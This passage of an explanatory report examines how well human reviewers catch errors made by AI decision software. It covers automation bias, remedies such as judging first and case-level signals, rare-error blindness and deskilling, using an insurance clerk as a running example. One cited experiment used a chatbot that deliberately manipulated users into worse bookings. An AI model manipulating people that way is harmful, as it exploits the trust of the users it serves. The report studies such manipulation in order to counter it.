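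Other reviewers may go wrong for different reasons. In Krass's (2025) interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, describes an experiment with fact-checkers. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it gave a 95 per cent chance that a statement was true. Moehring attributes this mainly to overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists assessed their own evidence roughly correctly but neglected the AI's.

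### Counting the same evidence twice

Danish family doctors ignored the overlap even when researchers told them about it. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 of them descriptions of hypothetical patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated each patient's chance of infection, saw a positive or negative result and estimated again. Some saw results from a dipstick, the usual quick urine test, and others from an AI tool. The researchers set both to detect 80 per cent of infections and correctly clear 60 per cent of uninfected patients.

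Doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, and by 41 per cent less after an AI result. About a third of the doctors who saw AI results barely responded to them, compared with 7 per cent of those who saw dipstick results. Some of this may be sensible caution, since doctors have reason to doubt the advertised accuracy of an unfamiliar product. But the doctors responded more to positive results when the researchers stated a higher accuracy, so they were not simply ignoring the figures.

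The doctors also misjudged how informative each of the AI's results was. At the stated accuracy, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one divides them by three. For a patient with an even chance of infection, the correct estimates are therefore 67 per cent after a positive result and 25 per cent after a negative one. The doctors' average response to the AI implies about 65 and 35 per cent, as if both results were equally informative. Their response to the dipstick implies about 68 and 23 per cent, very close to the correct estimates. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors had learned in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but had no such rule for the AI.

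This affected treatment. When a negative result should have made doctors reconsider antibiotics, they were 38 per cent less likely to drop the prescription if the result came from the AI. The patients were fictional, so nobody can say which prescriptions were mistakes, but doctors with the same habit in a clinic would prescribe more antibiotics to people the tool had rated unlikely to need them.

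In three further cases, doctors saw both a dipstick result and an AI result. The researchers told some of them that the AI result already took the dipstick into account, and repeated this on every decision screen. These doctors should have changed their estimates by about 7 percentage points less than the others, for whom the two results were independent, but the change was practically the same. They were also more likely to prescribe after two positive results than after an equally informative positive result from the AI alone.

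An insurance clerk could easily do the same. If the policyholder has made five claims in two years, that history may already have contributed to the fraud score of 82. When the clerk reads about those claims in the file and takes them as confirmation of the score, she counts them twice.

### What judges and call screeners know

At work, reviewers often have information that an experiment leaves out. A judge, for example, sees the defendant in court. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined whether discretion helped American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent did better.

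This is discouraging evidence about the typical judge, though it doesn't show that judges have nothing to add. The evidence also depends on statistical inference, because nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. A court might want to give discretion only to the judges who use it well, but it would need long records to identify them. Even the clerk's 87 overrides, 42 of them good, are too few to tell whether she helps or harms, because her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 59 per cent.

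The clearest case for review comes from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its screeners use a risk score based on public records to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those the software should have produced. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

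The screeners had an advantage over the radiologists and the Danish doctors because they knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account. The miscalculations were also unrelated to how difficult a call was, so a wrong score could clearly conflict with everything else the screeners knew. The study shows that they could distinguish miscalculated scores from correctly calculated ones, but not that their decisions made children safer, since a correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a family.

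### Discrimination

A reviewer may spot a miscalculated score in a single file, but usually can't spot discrimination that way. If software wrongly refuses 15 per cent of genuine claims from one ethnic group and 10 per cent from another, each refusal may come with a plausible reason. A clerk who reads one claim at a time would have to notice five extra refusals in every hundred genuine claims. An analyst could find the difference by comparing the totals for each group, without opening a file.

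*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany could override an AI's recommendations, but they were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their review did not protect against discrimination.

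Reviewers can also add discrimination of their own. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Suppose software makes 100 wrongful refusals in each of two groups, and a clerk corrects 60 in the group she thinks of as honest and 30 in the other. After her review, 40 wrongful refusals remain in the first group and 70 in the second, a disparity that an audit of the software alone would miss.

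The evidence for selective adherence is mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found it in one Dutch experiment, where people followed stereotypical advice more readily whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find it when they repeated the test with civil servants, who took part shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, which is possible, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

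### What the reviewer has to add

Human review improves decisions only if the reviewer has relevant information that the software has not already used, or can recognise the cases in which the software fails. The hotline screeners had both advantages. The radiologists had the clinical history, which improved their readings, but much of their other evidence came from the image the AI had also examined. On a standard scale of diagnostic accuracy, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85, and even an ideal combination of its evidence with the radiologists' would have scored only 0.88.

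In the insurer's case, the clerk's final say is most valuable when she can find out something new. If the software has confused the policyholder with someone of the same name, a phone call may settle the matter. If she has only the photographs and invoice that the software has already processed, then to improve on its decisions she would have to interpret them better, or at least make different mistakes and know when to trust her judgment over the software's.

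She also needs to know which evidence is new. Moehring suggests training AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using, even if this makes the systems less accurate on their own. Huang and colleagues mention the same approach and an alternative, in which the software combines all the evidence and the doctor does not see the separate results. The alternative would prevent double counting, but it would make it harder for the doctor to notice when one of those results was wrong.

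## Which ways of organising a review help people catch errors?

A reviewer may have knowledge that the software lacks and still fail to use it, because she sees the recommendation before she has thought about the case. Most remedies aim to change one term in the comparison p × q × L > c, which determines whether checking is worth her effort. Warnings and confidence signals change the error rate she expects (p). Training should help her find more of the errors (q), accountability makes a missed error worse for her (L), and a good explanation reduces the effort of each check (c). Other remedies do not depend on her choosing to check. The insurer can require her to judge the case before she sees the output, or ask a colleague to judge it too.

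### Judging before seeing the output

An insurer could hide the fraud score until the clerk has recorded her own decision. If the two differ, she knows the claim needs a second look, and she has her own reasons to weigh against the score. Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts quick judgement and makes the person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

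In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the forcing designs, others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

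| Picked the right ingredient, per cent | AI wrong | AI right (estimated) | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49 | 40 | 42 |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8 | 72 | 56 |
| Forcing designs | 27 | 67 | 57 |

The estimates in the middle column follow from the other two. Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people without any AI still did much better on those meals. It also seems to have made people follow slightly fewer correct suggestions, so overall accuracy hardly changed. On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of suggestions are wrong. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, but a loss of this kind can stop a remedy for over-reliance from improving decisions. An insurer might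 still accept a small loss in overall accuracy if the errors forcing prevents are the serious ones.

The 27 per cent is an average across the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so it is only weak evidence for judging first in particular. The intensive-care physicians in the London simulation also chose their own doses before seeing a recommendation, and they stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations. But they all worked in that order, so we don't know how many they would have stopped if they had seen the recommendations first.

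Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Participants who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. An insurer that let its clerks choose the design they liked most could therefore end up with one that lets more errors through. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly increased the number of complete correct answers, which included the replacement ingredient, only among participants who enjoy demanding mental work.

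*AI Watchdog* (2026), a later experiment, found no benefit from another kind of forcing, which required people to reply to a warning. Its 150 participants made decisions while talking to a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example into booking a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. Without help, they followed its recommendations 71.7 per cent of the time. A warning that they could dismiss during the conversation reduced this to 53.7 per cent. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0 per cent, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. The extra effort may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, but the experiment did not measure attention. The result suggests that more effort does not always help, but it is not evidence against judging a case in advance, which is a very different task from replying to a warning.

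The main drawback of judging first is that it takes longer. A clerk who decides every claim before seeing the score saves no reading time, and saving that time may have been why the insurer bought the software. But the insurer gets a record of her first judgements, which it can use to see whether the software tends to correct her or mislead her. It could get much of that information by hiding the score on only a random sample of claims.

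### Explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer see where the software went wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that most influenced the answer. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

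On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84 per cent of the time and people alone 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer scored 88. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. But people who saw explanations tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy.

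One likely reason is that these explanations gave reasons to accept the AI's answer. The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations help when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In the first study, some of the 340 online participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

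In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Solving a maze that size takes a lot of work, but following a coloured line until it hits a wall is quick. When the researchers instead wrote the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which contained the same information but was tedious to check, people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation.

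In an exploratory version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. That group is very small, and a reviewer adds little if the software can already mark its own mistakes. But the comparison between the list and the highlighted route is convincing, because the two differed only in how much work it took to check them.

The form of an explanation can strongly affect whether a reviewer catches an error, as with the fraud score of 82 that came from confusing two people of the same name. If the software explains the score by listing three earlier fraud investigations, the clerk has more reason to refuse the claim. But if it shows the date of birth in the investigation records beside the policyholder's, she can see in a few seconds that the records belong to someone else.

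Many tasks do not allow such a simple check. A heatmap on an X-ray shows which area influenced the software, but not whether the software interpreted the shadow there correctly. This may partly explain why medical results are mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, researchers reported that these aids made the software easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22, some of which are among the 38, the format mattered, and some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance. These counts do not show how large the effects were.

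### General warnings

A warning that the software makes mistakes is easy to give, but its effect is unreliable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified pictures of tissue as showing a fictitious disease or not. The right answer depended on whether the picture had more dark or more light cells. An AI gave advice on 60 pictures, including ten of one type that it always got wrong.

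In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who had read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13 per cent of the misleading pictures, compared with 20 per cent for those who had read that 80 per cent were correct and 29 per cent for those given no information. The only statistically significant difference was between the "20 per cent wrong" group and the group given no information, in the second half of the assisted task. The difference between the two wordings was not significant, although Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy. The information did not appear to affect performance when the AI was right.

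The second experiment used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. Among 198 online volunteers, those who read it made errors on about 17 per cent of the misleading pictures, compared with about 30 per cent for the others. The third experiment repeated the test with 243 new volunteers, and the warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. Those who read it made errors on 32 per cent of the misleading pictures, compared with 35 per cent for those who did not. People who worked without AI made errors on only 4 per cent of the same pictures, so nearly all of the extra errors associated with the AI remained despite the warning.

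When the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it still tended to repeat its mistake. In the third experiment, the error rate on such pictures was 15 per cent for people who had read the warning, 24 per cent for those who had not, and 6 per cent for people who had never had AI help. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced what people picked up from the AI, since only the group without the warning did significantly worse than the unaided group. But the difference between the groups with and without the warning was not significant, so the evidence for this benefit is weak too.

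Warnings may achieve so little because people who know how often an AI is wrong still have to work out which of its answers are wrong. In the third experiment, over 80 per cent of participants with AI help said they had noticed errors. These participants put the AI's error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the true 17, whether or not they had read the warning. They still followed the AI on many of the misleading pictures.

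### Signals for individual cases

A signal that points to particular cases could solve that problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one with 72 physicians who had received training in AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models supplied the ratings, and their average determined the colour of the light.

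Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the effect could be very small or quite large. If the signals helped only with the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which helped. The weak results for general warnings suggest that the traffic light did more. The results of *AI Watchdog* also suggest this, because a warning during the conversation reduced compliance significantly, whereas a briefing beforehand reduced it to about 60 per cent, a change that could be chance.

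The traffic light depends on other models detecting the first model's errors. The registration of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the planned raters. GPT-5.1 also generates the recommendations, so in ordinary use it would be rating its own work. The trial was easier for the raters in this respect because the researchers had added the errors, and a model can detect an added error even if it is bad at detecting mistakes it would make itself.

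A second model can be of little help to a reviewer if it shares the first one's mistakes. In the earlier example, the clerk catches 42 of the software's 100 errors on her own. Her insurer then adds a second model that puts a red light on 80 of the errors and a green light on the other 20. She catches 70 per cent of the errors with a red light but only 20 per cent of those with a green one, because green reassures her, so she catches 60 in total. If the second model shares half of the first one's mistakes, it puts a green light on those 50 and a red light on 80 per cent of the rest. That leaves 40 errors with a red light and 60 with a green one, and she catches 40 in total, slightly fewer than she did with no signal.

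Averaging several raters' scores helps catch a mistake only if enough of the raters disagree with it. Under the registered rules, the light is red when the average rating is below ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests, green when it is 100 per cent, and orange in between. Suppose that accuracy is 85 per cent, two raters share the mistake and rate the recommendation at 98 per cent, and a third has doubts and rates it at 65. The average is 87, so the light is orange. Using the lowest rating instead would turn the light red, but would also produce more red lights on sound recommendations. Requiring 100 per cent for green is a sensible precaution, since one doubtful rater is enough to prevent a green light.

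An insurer could reduce the risk by using a check that does not depend on a similar model. A simple rule that compares names, dates of birth and addresses would catch the confusion between two policyholders, even if every language model assigned high confidence to the score.

### Accountability and training

People might be expected to check more carefully when they have to answer for mistakes, but Strong and colleagues found that medical studies often discussed accountability and rarely evaluated it. Experiments with pay are a rough substitute, since pay also gives mistakes a consequence. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 114 people solve large mazes, paying them one cent for each correct answer in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong exits when the higher amount was offered. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment had a similar result, although it combined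 the bonus with feedback.

Accountability can also backfire when a manager questions a clerk only about overrides, because the clerk can avoid questions by agreeing with the system. If the manager instead examines a random sample of all the clerk's decisions, the clerk does best by deciding correctly.

The threat of blame also has little effect if missed errors are rarely discovered. In the earlier example with an error rate of 5 per cent, the average check saved the clerk £4 and cost her £3. But if the manager discovers only one missed error in ten, the average check saves her just 40p. To make checking worthwhile for her, the manager would have to discover at least three quarters of missed errors or make the penalty much larger. Punishing a few unlucky clerks harshly would be unfair, so better auditing is preferable.

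Training has a weaker record than its popularity suggests. In the earlier Pakistani trial, flawed recommendations still did harm after a 20-hour course, although the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which a forcing step at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. People may forget to apply a general lesson when they are busy, which would explain this result.

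More specific practice may work better. Vicente and Matute cite experiments in which people who saw an AI fail early followed it less, but they warn that a bad first impression can also make people too reluctant to use it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then an exercise with a chatbot. It notes that evidence on training at this stage is limited. An insurer could let clerks practise on old claims, some of them wrongly scored, and tell them after each decision whether they were right. This would help most if they learned to recognise the kinds of claim the software gets wrong.

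### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when she does not know what the software recommended. If she sees both the recommendation and the first reviewer's approval, she has two reasons to agree, and each reviewer may assume that the other has checked. Parasuraman and Manzey found that teams are also prone to automation bias, so adding reviewers is not enough.

In the example of 1,000 claims, the clerk let through 58 of the software's errors. Suppose a colleague with the same skills, who finds the same claims difficult, judges all 1,000 without the software. Her decisions differ from the clerk's on 163 claims. The colleague is right on 28 of these, where the clerk abandoned a correct answer to follow the software. The clerk is right on the other 135, where the software corrected a mistake that the colleague still makes. On the remaining 30 of the 58 software errors, both make the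 same wrong decision.

The second reviewer therefore exposes nearly half of the missed errors, but someone has to settle 163 disagreements, and in most of them the first decision was right. If that person settles them badly, the insurer could end up with worse decisions while using more than twice the staff time. A colleague who finds different claims difficult would be more useful. If her mistakes were independent of the clerk's, she would judge about 41 of the 58 missed errors correctly instead of 28. A fraud investigator or a plumber might therefore catch more of these errors than another clerk from the same office.

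Software can also be the second reader. Strong and colleagues cite a study of bleeding inside the skull in which AI support worked best in this role, alongside radiologists. If the radiologist finishes her own reading first, the software can flag something she missed, but its output cannot lead her to skip looking. She still has to resolve any disagreement between her reading and the software's, so she may drop a correct finding.

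### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Review takes less time if the software decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. The beer reviews in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* show how this could work. The AI was wrong on eight of the 50 reviews. Seven of those errors were among the 25 reviews it was less confident about, and one was among the other 25. The book reviews had the same split.

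If the AI had decided alone on the 25 beer reviews it was more confident about, it would have got 24 right. If people had judged the other 25 without help and scored their usual 82 per cent, they would have got 20 or 21 right. The combined accuracy would have been 89 per cent, the same as when people judged all 50 while seeing the AI's answer and confidence, but people would have had half as many reviews to read. However, the reviews the AI was less confident about are probably harder for people too. If people scored only 75 per cent on them, the combined accuracy would fall to about 86 per cent.

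Such a policy, like the one Agarwal and colleagues arrived at for chest X-rays, works only if the software's confidence predicts its errors well. The raw confidence scores for the beer and book reviews were unreliable, so the researchers first had to correct them using reviews with known answers. An insurer would need to do the same with its own claims, and do so again when the claims or the software changed.

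Reviewers still don't see the mistakes the system makes confidently. If one in 25 confident decisions were wrong, 500 such claims would include 20 errors. The confusion between two policyholders could easily be one of them, since a match on the wrong person's record can look very strong. The insurer could have clerks check a random sample of confident decisions. A sample of 100 would contain about four errors, which is enough to reveal the problem but not to protect most of the policyholders affected.

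### Effects and costs compared

Only the first two rows of the table come from trials with professionals. The last two are based on the calculations above, and the others come from experiments with online volunteers or students.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Size of effect | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals for individual cases | 72 physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | Diagnostic scores 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9) | False reassurance when the raters share the mistake |
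| Training | 44 physicians, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Unknown, but wrong advice still did harm after 20 hours | Staff time |
| Judging first and other forcing designs | 199 online workers, Buçinca and colleagues | Correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 8 to 27 per cent, with no overall gain | Time, effort and some lost benefit from right outputs |
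| Explanations that argue for the answer | About 100 online workers per group, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* | No significant overall gain, and a tendency to do worse when the AI was wrong | More convincing mistakes |
| Explanations that are easy to check | 340 online volunteers, Vasconcelos and colleagues | Less over-reliance in large mazes, no clear change in smaller ones | Suits only tasks with a quick check |
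| General warnings | 441 online volunteers in two experiments, Vicente and Matute | Errors on misleading pictures fell by about 12 points in one and 3 in the other | Almost none, but may give employers false comfort |
| Higher stakes for the reviewer | 114 online volunteers, Vasconcelos and colleagues | Less over-reliance with a bonus of 50 cents than with one cent | Bonuses, or audits to find missed errors |
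| A second reviewer who does not see the output | Calculation for 1,000 claims | Exposes 28 of 58 missed errors | Twice the reading, and 163 disagreements to settle |
| Sending only uncertain cases to people | Calculation from 50 beer reviews | About the same accuracy for half the reading, at best | Nobody sees the confident mistakes |

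## How do volume, rare errors and lost skill weaken review?

Forcing steps, warning signals and second opinions all need a reviewer with the time, attention and skill to use them. Better software tends to reduce all three, because an organisation that trusts its software puts more cases through it, and its reviewers see fewer errors and do less of the original work themselves.

### Fifty seconds a case

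Suppose the insurer's software now handles 2,000 claims a day and four clerks review them all. If each clerk works seven hours, they have 28 hours between them, or about 50 seconds a claim. In that time a clerk can read the recommendation and glance at the photographs. A ten-minute phone call to sort out a confusion between two policyholders uses up the time for 12 claims.

If a proper check takes five minutes, the four clerks can check 336 of the day's 2,000 claims, about one in six. Checking them all would take 24 clerks. The insurer could ask its four clerks to spend five minutes on each of the 200 most doubtful claims, but that would leave 23 seconds for each of the others.

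Short deadlines did little harm in the pathology and puzzle experiments, but a tissue image or a puzzle fits on one screen. A clerk has to open the invoice, read it and compare it with the policy. If she has no time to open it, she cannot see the evidence against the score, however alert she is.

### Why people miss rare errors

Even with enough time, reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial version of airport baggage screening. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people's miss rate rose four-fold when prevalence, the share of images containing a target, fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

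Professionals are also prone to missing rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test session, where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work than in the test. Daily work differs from a test in other ways, such as interruptions, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but the laboratory results make it a likely cause.

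Many of these misses happen because people stop looking too soon. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, people searching for rare targets inspect less of each image before deciding that it contains none. They can also become so used to answering "nothing here" that they do it before they finish looking. Unlike the clerk who works out that a check is not worth her effort, the people in these experiments were trying to find the targets.

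At an error rate of 1 per cent, 20 of the insurer's 2,000 daily outputs are wrong. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 40 per cent or more for untrained people searching for rare targets. If the clerks miss 30 per cent of the errors, they let six wrong outputs through each day.

The true number could be lower or higher than six. Someone searching an X-ray or a suitcase has to find a faint shape in a cluttered picture, whereas a wrong date of birth is plain to anyone who looks at it. The clerk also has to decide whether each claim is genuine, and both genuine and forged claims may be fairly common even if the software's mistakes are rare. But the people in the laboratory searches had no software telling them that the case was fine. In several of the experiments on automation bias, reviewers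 missed more than half of the wrong outputs even though at least a quarter of the outputs were wrong. The figure of six is therefore an illustration, not a prediction for any particular office. An office would need to seed errors among its own cases to find out how many its reviewers miss.

When errors are rarer, each one is more likely to get through, but the total number that get through does not usually rise. Suppose the software used to get 4 per cent of claims wrong and the clerks missed 15 per cent of those errors, letting 12 through each day. Now the software gets 1 per cent wrong and the clerks miss 30 per cent of the errors, so six get through. The policyholders are better off, although the clerks have become worse at finding errors. The clerks also find fewer errors for the time they spend. They used to catch 68 in 28 hours of review, about one every 25 minutes, and now they catch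 one every two hours.

An insurer that sees so few errors may decide that the same four clerks can handle 8,000 claims a day. At a 1 per cent error rate, the software gets 80 of those claims wrong. If the clerks still miss 30 per cent of the errors, 24 get through, twice as many as before the software improved. The clerks would probably miss more than that, since they now have less than 13 seconds for each claim.

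The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy was to add bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. An insurer could copy it by starting each shift with practice claims, half of them wrongly scored. But the software is right on 1,980 of the 2,000 real claims, so if the practice made clerks wrongly override an extra 1% of those, they would make about 20 correct decisions wrong and catch at most six more errors.

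### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automation gradually erodes the skills of people who operate industrial processes. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to monitor the system, which is tiring, and step in when it fails. But she no longer does the routine work that would keep her skills up, so she has to handle the most difficult situations with little practice. Bainbridge concluded that these operators need more training than their predecessors, even though they seem to do less.

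If an insurer lets software decide the easy claims and sends only the uncertain ones to people, a new clerk may never learn what a normal plumber's invoice looks like. Earlier clerks learned this by settling ordinary claims all day. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies the same reasoning to present-day AI. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by software and may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The example is plausible, but the article has no measurements of lost skill.

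### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known measurements of lost skill come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

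The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After they began using it, the figure for colonoscopies done without it was 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The confidence interval for the six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

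The doctors' workload rose in the same months. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of patients in the study, including those examined with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Higher volume could therefore explain part of the fall, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase in patients as a possible confounder.

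Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look helpful in randomised trials partly because the doctors in those trials have become worse at working without it. But a change in the patients or the working conditions could have lowered the later detection rates both with and without the AI, in which case the AI helped a little and nobody lost any skill. After adjustment, the drop from 28.4 to 25.3 per cent could be due to chance, so the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

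If the doctors did get worse, three months is a short time to lose a skill they had practised for an average of nearly 28 years. A change of habit is more likely, such as waiting for the AI's marker instead of searching the whole image. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, although these were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate decline.

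In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the result is not a reason to retreat from AI. They call the change "skill reallocation" because a tool that reliably spots growths lets doctors give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Their explanation makes sense for examinations with AI, but the Polish detection rate fell in examinations without it, where doctors had to spot growths themselves. It fell even though almost half of those doctors' later examinations were unassisted, which already gave them regular practice without AI. Replying to these and other critics, Budzyń's team described its study as hypothesis-generating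 and asked for better trials.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, prospective trial in Norway. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because the national registry records this without waiting for laboratory results.

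| Patients with a growth found, per cent | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The odds in Poland fell by 31 per cent after adjustment, so a loss that large is unlikely in the Norwegian group. The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to judge because several of them performed few examinations in the last phase. They found more polyps with AI, but they were also gaining experience over roughly two years, which could have hidden some loss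 of skill.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and a habit of waiting for the marker may fade once the marker is gone. The Norwegian count also leaves out the smallest polyps. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

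Other evidence also does not show lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI did not decline over three years, although the doctors may have improved for other reasons. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found better quality measures in the later work of trainees who had learned with AI, but their study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Sánchez searched for research on clinicians' skills after exposure to AI and found direct evidence of a loss only in the Polish study.

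Colonoscopy is also a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because the doctors still hold the camera, examine every patient and remove the growths. The clerk who no longer decides ordinary claims loses much more practice, and may do so for years. Nobody has yet measured the resulting loss of skill as carefully as the Polish and Norwegian teams measured it in colonoscopy, so her insurer has no good estimate of how fast her unaided work will decline and has reason to test it from time to time.

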